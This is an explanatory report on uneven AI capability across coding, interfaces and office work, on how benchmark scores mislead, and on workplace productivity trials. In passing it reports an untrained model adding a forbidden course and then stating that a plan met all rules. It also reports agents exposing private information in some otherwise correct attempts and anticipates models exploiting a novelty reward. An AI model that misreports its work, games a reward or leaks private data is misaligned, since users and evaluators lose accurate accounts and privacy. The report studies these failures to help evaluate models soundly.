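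Tests of code are imperfect too, and METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed them. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports smaller gains from reinforcement learning on code than on mathematics, and attributes the difference partly to errors in the tests. Imperfect tests can still provide a reward that produces a strong coding model, but their errors may explain some of the code that maintainers reject.

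Grading is only part of the explanation, because models aren't good at everything a program can check. Codex, for example, lost points on the program-graded office exam. A skill that is easy to grade is easier to train, but a developer still has to train the model on it.

### Training on interfaces and office work

The grading explanation also predicts that better rewards would improve models' user interfaces and office work. Several experiments support this, at least for the parts of the work that researchers could turn into a list of requirements.

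Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained Ant Group's Ling-3.0-Flash model to build small interactive web applications. They first had it imitate examples, which raised its pass rate on the MiniAppBench test from 9.05% to 26.85%. They then applied reinforcement learning with a rubric for each application, which might, for example, require a panel to open after a click.

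An all-or-nothing reward barely helped. The model earned 1 if the application met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and its pass rate rose only to 27.00%. A graded reward worked better. Code that was invalid earned 0, and valid code that would not run earned 0.1. An application that ran earned

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P is the sum of the penalties for unmet requirements. An application with penalties of 0.25 would earn 0.8. This raised the pass rate to 33.00%. Jin and colleagues then had the judge point out which lines of code had probably caused each fault, and the training put more weight on those lines when an attempt was worse than average. The pass rate reached 41.25%, about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from late 2025.

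The gains were uneven, and results for applications classed as tools fell from 31.6% to 24.1%. The rubrics mainly covered what an application should do, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to make attractive pages this way.

Training also improves models at office work. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools, and experts wrote the grading criteria. After one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 completed 36.76% of new tasks, up from 25.37%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use.

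*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, slides, calendars and web research. A program, rather than a model judge, graded the final state of the files and services against several criteria. After post-training, the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B passed 11 of 40 held-out tasks (27.5%), up from 4 (10.0%).

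Much office work can therefore have a verifiable reward if someone designs the tasks for it. But the criteria in these experiments were limited to what their writers could state in advance, and none of the experiments checked whether a manager or client would have accepted the work.

### Does training on code or mathematics help elsewhere?

The ease of grading code would matter less if training on code improved everything else. Direct tests of this are rare and use models much smaller than frontier models. Many train the models on mathematics, where a program can also check the answers.

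*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) each applied reinforcement learning to mathematics alone. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open model built in stages, one of which had only coding-agent tasks. The table compares these results with those for web applications and office tasks. All changes are in percentage points or test points.

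| Experiment | Model | Reinforcement learning on | Change in the trained field | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 mathematics problems | +3.1 | −1.8 on code and knowledge-based questions |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics problems | +26.1 | +7.5 on conversation, instructions and similar tests |
| *Rufus-Air* | Rufus-Air | About 4,000 coding-agent tasks | +1.4 and +2.2 | −0.5 on instructions, −0.2 on mathematics |
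| Jin and colleagues | Ling-3.0-Flash | Web applications | +14.4 | +1.7 on instructions, +0.3 on mathematics |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 363 office tasks | +17.5 | +5.8 on software repairs |

The evidence against broad transfer comes mainly from Hu and colleagues. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on code, mathematics or both gained an average of 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on questions about law, finance, medicine and factual tables. They also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. The copy trained on code got significantly worse at the knowledge-based questions. Training on such questions improved performance in mathematics.

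Some of these results may reflect the format of the answers more than the knowledge behind them. One model that Hu and colleagues studied scored 3.26% on PubMedQA before its extra training in finance. The answers on that test are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score far higher. The model probably gave many answers in a form that the grading program didn't recognise.

The same problem may have exaggerated Huan and colleagues' positive result. About 60% of the average gain outside reasoning tasks came from one test of conversational questions, on which the model scored only 10% before training. Its score on a test of following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. The model had not previously been trained as an assistant, so it may have learned to give a clear final answer as well as to reason.

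*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) supports this reading. When a model had already been trained to follow instructions, reinforcement learning on code improved its results on most of the other tests. A model without that earlier training carried the rigid format of the coding data into other tasks, which made its answers hard for the grading program to extract. Frontier models already follow instructions well, so the first result is more relevant to them.

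The training method matters too. Huan and colleagues trained two more copies of their model to imitate a larger model's solutions to the mathematics problems. The copies' average scores on non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7% to 21.1% and 29.0%. With reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, behaviour on unrelated text changed much less. A developer who trains a model on code by imitation alone could therefore damage its other skills.

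Transfer is limited even within programming. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that practice on short, self-contained programs did little to improve models' repairs to large code bases. Practice at documenting large code bases helped more, presumably because, like making repairs, it involves navigating many files. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training on other fields improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance on questions about tables improved mainly with practice on tables. This suggests that training on code may do little to teach a model to handle spreadsheets.

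The office experiment is the most encouraging, though it tests transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to coding. Ritchie and colleagues included no software engineering in the 363 training tasks, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same training run and also reports a gain of 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.

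This result still comes from one run with one model. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, which may explain some of the gain. Ritchie and colleagues, like the researchers behind the customer support simulation and the 14,000 coding attempts, work for Surge AI, which makes such training tasks. It would be useful to see an unconnected group repeat the result, and to see the reverse experiment, with training on code and tests on office files.

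Ways of working seem to transfer best. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared training environments for agents and found that those requiring agents to sort through a lot of information and make long plans best preserved other skills. A box-pushing puzzle did better than simulated household chores, so realism did not explain the differences. Large software projects also involve a lot of information and long plans, so practice on them should help with long office tasks. There is less reason to expect it to improve how a slide looks.

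### Developers have more reason to train on code

In a June 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work*, Andrew Ambrosino, who leads development of OpenAI's Codex desktop app, gave two reasons why models are better at code than at design. He said that design is harder to grade, and that AI companies favour coding because it speeds up their own research. A model that writes better experiments helps its developer build the next model far more than a model that makes better slides does.

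If priorities are the main reason, weak skills should improve quickly once a developer works on them. GPT-6 Astra's jump on AutomationBench after targeted training fits this, as do the gains from training on only a few hundred office tasks. But Ambrosino builds a product and may not know how OpenAI divides its training budget, and the companies do not publish how they divide theirs. The incentive to prioritize coding is also changing. According to Lenny's Newsletter, nearly all of OpenAI's employees now use Codex every week, including those who aren't engineers, and business customers want help with much more than code.

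Data may matter as much as priorities. A public software project often contains everything a training task needs: a description of the problem, the code before and after the fix, and tests. The office equivalent would be a manager's request, the source files, the first draft, the comments on it and the version that went to the client. Companies keep most of this private. Reports and slide decks are easy to find online, but usually only in their final form, with no record of what someone asked for or why they rejected an earlier version.

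That is why researchers have had to create office records themselves, as Mercor and Artificial Analysis did for their benchmarks. Coding tasks can be expensive too. Experts wrote all 1,700 tasks in Mehta and colleagues' coding experiment, but 1,000 of those could start from an existing code base.

A shortage of data can't explain poor interfaces in the same way. Every public website sends its layout code to the visitor's browser, so models have trained on enormous numbers of pages. Those pages also contain old techniques and accessibility errors, and the code doesn't show whether anyone found a page pleasant to use. The problem with interfaces is probably a lack of reliable judgments about quality, which is again a problem of grading.

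### A model may not see what it has made

A model writes an interface as text. The code for a chart label might specify its wording, font and starting point, but the browser works out where the label ends when it draws the page. To find out whether two labels overlap, the model has to open the page, take a screenshot and notice the overlap in the image. The same problem arises with slides, where a sentence that looks fine in the code may overflow its box.

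This predicts that models should do better when they look at their work, and that the remaining faults should be mostly visual. The first prediction has some support. Screenshots helped Qwen3.8 Max repair pages in AUV-Bench, and the models that inspected their files more often in AA-Briefcase tended to present their work better. Morris and colleagues connect uneven capability with Moravec's paradox, the much older observation that basic perception is harder for computers than advanced reasoning.

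But seeing the page is often not enough, since models in AUV-Bench usually failed to diagnose a flaw fully even with the original page for comparison. Some faults also don't require it. The judge in Jin and colleagues' experiment assessed web applications by reading their source code and working out what it would do, and this was enough to teach the model better behaviour. If a shopping basket loses its contents, for example, the fault is in the code's logic, so a model doesn't need to see the page well to fix it.

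Poor visual perception therefore explains crowded charts and overlapping labels better than it explains broken controls. The remedy also depends on the cause. A harness can require a model to take screenshots before it submits its work, but a model that misses the flaws in them needs better training in vision.

### Office work leaves requirements unstated

Coding tasks used for training usually spell out what the program must do. Mehta and colleagues' tasks, for example, listed edge cases, output formats and behaviour that had to stay the same. A request for a board presentation, however, might be one sentence long, and the person preparing the presentation is expected to know the house style, what the directors already understand, and which of three spreadsheets has the current figures.

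Some of this information is in files that the model could read, and some is only in people's heads. If missing information is the main obstacle, a model should do much better when the request includes it. Models did do much better on AutomationBench when they were given hints. But on AA-Briefcase, even the stronger models failed many checks for which the instructions contained all the information needed, so scattered information can't be the only problem.

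Models can also find the information they need and then fail to use it. Ritchie and colleagues examined office tasks that their model had failed before training and completed afterwards. In one, every university course in a study plan had to be at second-year level. The untrained model wrote down the rule and excluded STAT1010, a first-year course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added the course and wrote that the plan met all the rules. In another task, it found growth figures stored as spreadsheet formulas, treated them as non-numeric, and left them out of a report that needed them. The trained model reopened the file in a way that showed the calculated values.

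In a third case, the untrained model read part of a library catalogue in a spreadsheet, saved 44 history books to a new file and checked that file. It did not check whether it had read the whole catalogue, which had hundreds of history entries. The trained model compared two views of the workbook before relying on either. The untrained model made similar mistakes in software, removing functions from a program without looking for other code that still used them. Keeping track of facts across many files therefore seems to be a skill that coding and office work share and that training can improve.

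The training methods tend to remove unstated requirements. Before training, Jin and colleagues had a model expand each short request for a web application, settle the ambiguous choices and write the decisions into the request. This made the grading fair, because the rubric could then penalise the model being trained only for failing to meet requirements it had been given. But it also gave that model little practice at guessing what a user would want. A hidden rubric with unstated requirements would provide that practice if the rubric's writer had guessed correctly what users want.

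### Models may not use the skill they have

A model produces whatever its training has made most likely, which may be well below the best it can do. If so, simply asking for better work should improve the result, even if the request adds no new information, and a small amount of training should have a large effect.

Mehta and colleagues' coding experiment fits the second prediction. They trained only a small add-on to the open model Kimi K2.7 Code, in one pass through 1,700 tasks. The model's score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks instead of 1, even though none of the training tasks were that long.

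Even in its failed attempts on DeepSWE, the untrained model typically passed 86% of the tests of the new features. One request listed 20 requirements, including that two functions belong to a particular object. The model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it passed all 137. Another task was to write a program that decompresses files, but the machine had no compressed files to test it with. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could check whether its decompressor restored the originals.

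The training included no tasks about compression. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the technical knowledge and learned "a way of finishing work". They chose these examples from tasks the model newly solved, so they don't establish how often each habit made the difference. They tested only coding, but checking every requirement and looking for evidence of one's own mistakes would be just as useful in a financial report.

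The evidence about defaults is less clear for interfaces. Google's web guides greatly improved coding agents' results, but the guides gave advice as well as a reminder, so some of the gain may have come from new knowledge. A fairer test would ask for an accessible page without explaining how to make one. Asking doesn't always work, though, as Mollick found with the course website.

Training can also create bad defaults. The medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study became longer because length helped to satisfy the rubric, so a user who wanted a short answer would have to ask for one. Morris and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that verifiable rewards might make models more uneven by pushing them towards particular goals. Hu and colleagues' small mathematics model did become more uneven, but the coding stage in *Rufus-Air* barely reduced performance in other areas, so the effect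 isn't inevitable.

### Does good design need novelty and culture?

Ambrosino also made the stronger claim that good design depends on novelty and an understanding of culture, so it may remain hard for models even when grading improves. If this is right, better grading would make models more competent designers without making their work more novel.

Coding skill may fail to carry over to page design partly because good design depends more on originality. A correct repair to a sorting function stays correct however many programmers use it, whereas a striking page loses its effect when thousands of others copy it. A reward based on what people liked last year would push a model's designs towards last year's style, and using that reward to train a popular model would speed up the copying. A rubric has a similar limit, because it can award points for a clear heading but its writer can't list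 a good idea that nobody has had yet.

The similar-looking pages in Design Creativity Bench are consistent with this but don't establish it, since the similarity could be a default that training with a different reward would change.

Part of novelty is easy to measure, and a developer could use that benchmark's distinctiveness score as a reward. The score would be a poor reward on its own, since a distinctive page may not meet the brief. Combining it with a check against the brief and a rating of visual quality might produce varied, competent pages. But the model would probably also learn to exploit the score, perhaps with odd layouts that count as different without being more useful.

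Cultural fit is harder to score. Whether a joke suits a bank's website, or a colour scheme looks dated, depends on the audience and the year. Professional designers often disagree, so a single judge would have to favour some tastes over others. A model could learn a particular audience's preferences from recent examples, although examples alone did not get Epoch the style it wanted.

Much interface and office work needs little novelty. People expect a settings page to resemble other settings pages, and companies use templates to make documents look alike. A shopping basket should keep its contents, and a dialog box should respond to the Escape key, in any culture. Ambrosino's claim is most convincing for advertising, brand design and other work that has to stand out. It doesn't explain most of the faults that make people send back an ordinary dashboard or report, and better rewards have the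 best chance of reducing those faults.

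## How can evaluations mislead about general usefulness?

A model's score can be correct and still give a false idea of how much work the model can take over. Partial credit is the simplest way this happens. Suppose a board report has to pass 20 separate checks, and a model passes each check 90% of the time. Its average rubric score is 90%. If the checks are independent, the chance that a report passes all of them is only

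0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so someone would have to correct about seven reports in eight. At 99% per check, 82% of the reports would pass everything. A rise of nine points in the average would turn a model that nearly always needs correcting into one that usually doesn't.

This arithmetic illustrates the gap but can't predict it, because real checks depend on one another. A model that opens the wrong spreadsheet gets many figures wrong at once. With an average of 90% over 20 checks, the full-completion rate could be as high as 90%, if the model gets nine reports in ten completely right and the tenth completely wrong. It could also be zero, if every report fails exactly two checks. Checks also differ in importance. A wrong font and a wrong profit figure may each fail one check, but only the profit figure could mislead the board.

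Average scores can hide how rarely a model completes a task in full, so evaluators need to publish the full-completion rate too. The leading model on AA-Briefcase passed every check on only 3% of tasks, and Epoch would have sent back every piece of work in a set that scored 65% on average.

A full-completion rate can also understate the quality of an agent's work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks. In one, the user wants a short note recommending a restaurant for dinner after work, and the agent has 180 files to consult. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email shows that a private party has booked it. Baan Thai has a free table, but at a more distant branch. The user also asks which files settled the questions of budget and timing.

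Of 846 attempts, 828 (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed all nine checks. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. These are real failures because the user asked for the file names, but nearly every note would have satisfied someone who only needed a restaurant.

Elsewhere in the benchmark, the strict standard caught more serious problems, which a test of correctness alone would have missed. Agents met every correctness requirement in 40,871 attempts, but in 4,560 of these (11%) they broke a safety requirement, such as the ban on exposing private information.

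### Scores that are too high

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is the best-documented cause of inflated scores. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, which many AI developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of what three models had memorized about these tasks. GPT-5 received each task with its human solution and had 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. In cases of strong contamination, a model judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

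All three models had seen at least some of the tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the solution, including line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Such memorization helps most when a task is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web toolkit Django, had hidden tests that required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. A programmer who didn't already know about this setting would probably have failed, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1.

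OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The contamination test doesn't show how many points contamination added, so it's a good reason to distrust small gains but not to dismiss the scores altogether.

Evaluators can check for contamination by repeating a test with newer material. Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game that the models know a lot about. At the basic difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 35% of games in the sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Astra's skill doesn't come only from what people have written about the old game.

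A developer can also train towards a benchmark without leaked answers, by practising on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student specifically for the SAT, the American university admissions test. Stanford HAI describes accusations in 2025 that Meta had used specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to rank higher on leaderboards and might have trained on test data, which Meta disputed. It also cites Singh and colleagues, who found that training on data like Arena's can improve results on tests derived from Arena.

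Testing several variants of a model and publishing only the highest rating inflates that rating, even if no variant is better than the others. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 6 points, the highest will on average be about 9 points too high, and the company will seem to have improved its model.

Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. SWE-bench could only use repairs that came with tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed those tests. Everyday requests suit automatic tests even less. Koc and colleagues used only automatic tests for just ten of their 100 tasks, because most requests called for something like a note, a reply or an edited file. A benchmark limited to automatic tests would have excluded the other 90.

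Clean instructions and tidy records raise scores too. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks on WorkBench, but its successor, Fable 5.2, passed only 61.9% of its attempts on ShellBench. A typical ShellBench request has 43 words, and a typical workspace has 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. These messier conditions can't explain the whole gap, because 77 of the ShellBench tasks also require the agent to name the files it used.

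### Can a model judge be trusted?

AI models used as judges may give work higher scores for being long or looking good. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge scored the newest models it graded far too highly.

Such preferences have less influence when the questions are narrower. The ShellBench judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, opens the finished files and checks one short true-or-false statement at a time, for example that a note names the right restaurant. Koc and colleagues had people grade 290 of the same statements without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the human answer on 89.9% of the 278 statements that had a clear one. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

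Judges' errors can therefore distort a strict score in both directions. Wrongly failing one criterion is enough to fail a good submission, and a fifth of the judge's fails were wrong. An overall pass is also less certain than it looks, because a typical task has seven or eight criteria and a wrong pass on any of them makes the overall pass wrong. If 6% of passes on individual criteria are wrong and the errors are independent, people would have failed about 40% of the submissions that passed on eight criteria. The true share is probably lower, since a submission that really meets seven criteria is more likely to meet the eighth, but it is unknown because Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol also came third in the ranking it helped to produce, and the study did not test whether it favours its own work.

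### Who ran the test, and with what settings?

Developers often test their own models, and they choose the settings. Stanford HAI notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports. But when Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, several older models scored close to what their developers had reported.

Honest testers can also get different results for the same model. The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs word the questions differently and use different settings for "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

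Agents' scores also depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the computing resources could shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. A developer that runs its own model on a more powerful machine than a rival used could therefore take first place without having a better model. A developer can also change the test itself, as Anthropic did when it altered the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0.

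### Scores that are too low

A broken task lowers the score of a model that does the work correctly. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one repair called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working program that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and covered things the description left out. One human repair fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, and its tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

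If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than about 84% on the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The apparent slowdown in AI progress may therefore have been mostly due to a shortage of fair tasks. A model that scored well above 84% would probably have solved some tasks from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Broken tasks distort comparisons of the same model before and after training less, since they are the same both times.

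Stanford HAI warns that flaws can also move weaker models up the rankings and penalise better ones. Researchers have developed a statistical method that uses the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious questions, such as those that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right. Up to 84% of the questions it flagged were flawed.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of missing guidance on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development. In 25 stages, at least one test depended on a name or file location that the instructions didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. The affected parts of the software failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. To check that hidden names could cause such failures, Ding changed the reference solutions so that each lacked one hidden name. In 126 of 128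 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

Removing the affected tests hardly changed the agents' ranking, so the flaw affected their scores more than their order. Ding also examined four other benchmarks. At least a third of the tasks had this flaw when the instructions came from release notes or an AI summary, but almost none did when someone had written or screened the tasks with the tests in mind.

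Office tests can have a similar problem. If the files don't include a company's style guide, a low score for style reflects the missing guide as much as the model's ability. But a professional would often know that such a guide exists and ask for it, so filling every gap in the instructions would make the test too easy.

Many scores understate what current models can do because they are old. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, but six months earlier the best models struggled to win at all. The best scores on AutomationBench rose at least fourfold between April and December 2026. Stanford HAI found that frontier models gained 30 points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI.

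### How much does the harness matter?

Since a model works through a harness, a poor harness can hide its ability. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Using the same harness for every model is the fairest way to compare them, but it may not show each model's best performance. Adapting the harness to each model shows more of its ability but risks tuning the harness to the test.

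ShellBench is a much broader comparison. Koc and colleagues based its tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. They first published results in November 2026 and expanded them in December to 19 models in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. Every combination of model and harness except one attempted each task three times at each of three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. There were 84,600 attempts in total.

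Koc and colleagues found that, for a given harness, the best and worst models differed by a median of 47.9 percentage points. For a given model, the best and worst harnesses differed by a median of 8.3 points. So the choice of model matters far more than the choice of harness when the options include weak models.

Among the five highest-scoring models, though, the median gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses, so the choice of harness matters at least as much as the choice of model.

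| Model | Average | Worst harness | Best harness | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 60.1% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 60.0% | 65.3% | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 56.6% | 60.6% | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 54.1% | 63.7% | 60.4% | 56.3% |

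Some of the gap between harnesses is chance, because the best and worst of five results would differ a little even if the harnesses were identical. The variation in scores between repeated attempts suggests that chance accounts for only about two points. Picking the five best models also guarantees that their scores are close together, so the comparison may not hold for other groups of strong models.

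No harness was best for every model. Averaged over the 18 models that ran in all five, the harnesses scored between 42.2% and 44.7%. Larger differences came from particular pairings of model and harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both did much worse in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, than in any other harness. The harnesses differ in their tools, instructions and software, so the results don't show the cause. Koc and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, but it came third of the five, so there's no sign that they biased the test in its favour.

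Effort mattered even more than the harness for some models. More effort usually helped, though Gemini 4 Carbon did worse with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9% with more effort. GPT-6.2 Astra is fourth in the table by average score, but it scored highest of all 19 models at the highest effort setting. An evaluator who tested each model once, at the lowest setting, would have put GPT-6.2 Astra ten points behind Fable 5.2 instead of three points ahead.

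Cost can matter more than any of these differences. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only about a point less than GPT-6 Astra, but cost an estimated 19 cents per attempt instead of $1.10. Reliability matters too. Across all the models, at least one of three attempts passed 59.9% of the time, but all three passed only 26.5% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, all three would pass only 8% of the time. So agents are fairly dependable on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others, and an average doesn't show which tasks they can be trusted with.

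### Who checks the benchmarks?

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an effort to provide consistent information about the quality of benchmarks. Later that month, Epoch announced four new verdicts, rating one benchmark Verified and three Flawed. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common bad ones are, but it's telling that reviewers lacked enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.

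Stanford HAI reports that many widely used benchmarks have inadequate documentation, don't say whether differences are statistically significant, and lack the code others need to repeat the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark designers define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, and choose representative tasks. It also advises them to acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it's meant to.

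That last recommendation is the hardest to meet when evaluating general usefulness. For example, a test might perfectly measure a model's skill with spreadsheet formulas and still be a poor guide to whether the model can prepare a budget.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the simpler rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. Even careful studies may not fully meet this standard. Readers can use ShellBench's archived records to reproduce the pass rates for 79 of its 94 combinations of model and harness, but the other 15 depend on a final list of accepted runs that Koc and colleagues did not release with the results.

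### How to read a score

A reader without time for an audit can still ask five questions about a score. GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench serves as an example.

1. **What was asked?** The tasks were everyday personal requests with short instructions and many files. The score is relevant to someone who wants a personal assistant, but much less so to someone who wants a programmer or a web designer.
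2. **Who graded the work?** GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 tasks and programs graded the other ten. The judge agreed with people on about nine verdicts in ten, so small differences between models mean little.
3. **What counts as a pass?** An attempt had to meet every requirement. The 62.5% is an average over five harnesses and three effort settings, and Astra passed all three attempts only 48.8% of the time. A user who needs the same task done every week should look at the lower figure.
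4. **What would a person score?** The study doesn't say, so 62.5% could be better or worse than a human assistant. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, for example, the best model's low score looks less dismal once one learns that people did badly too. Hong and colleagues point out that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, rather than by human performance.
5. **How old is the result?** The tests ran from 7 November to 2 December 2026, so they are recent. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did better at the highest effort setting, and a buyer who read only the averages would have picked the older model.

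## What happens when people use these models at work?

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, but at work a person chooses what to delegate, checks the result and fixes any mistakes. The benefit therefore depends on that person's time as well as the model's skill. Randomised experiments measure the benefit best, but the main ones used AI tools from 2025 or earlier. Records of people's work are more recent, but people who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. Users' opinions are the least reliable evidence, because people have badly misjudged how much time AI saves them.

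### Trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, and its result no longer describes current tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

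Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

Screen recordings suggest that, when using AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and reading the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. They also knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to contribute. The same tools might have helped them in an unfamiliar or much smaller project.

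METR began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot.

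These estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI. Programmers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but the trial is weak evidence of how much.

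People's own estimates are far higher. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for data a simple chart would have covered. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the 2025 trial had been, reported the smallest gains.

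### More code, but how much more software?

Records from 2026 show large increases in the amount of code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI with engineers who used neither. Over nearly four months, the adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have without the tools, and the gain did not clearly fade. But the adopters chose to use the tools, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gain, and a merged pull request may be worth very little. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs all three researchers.

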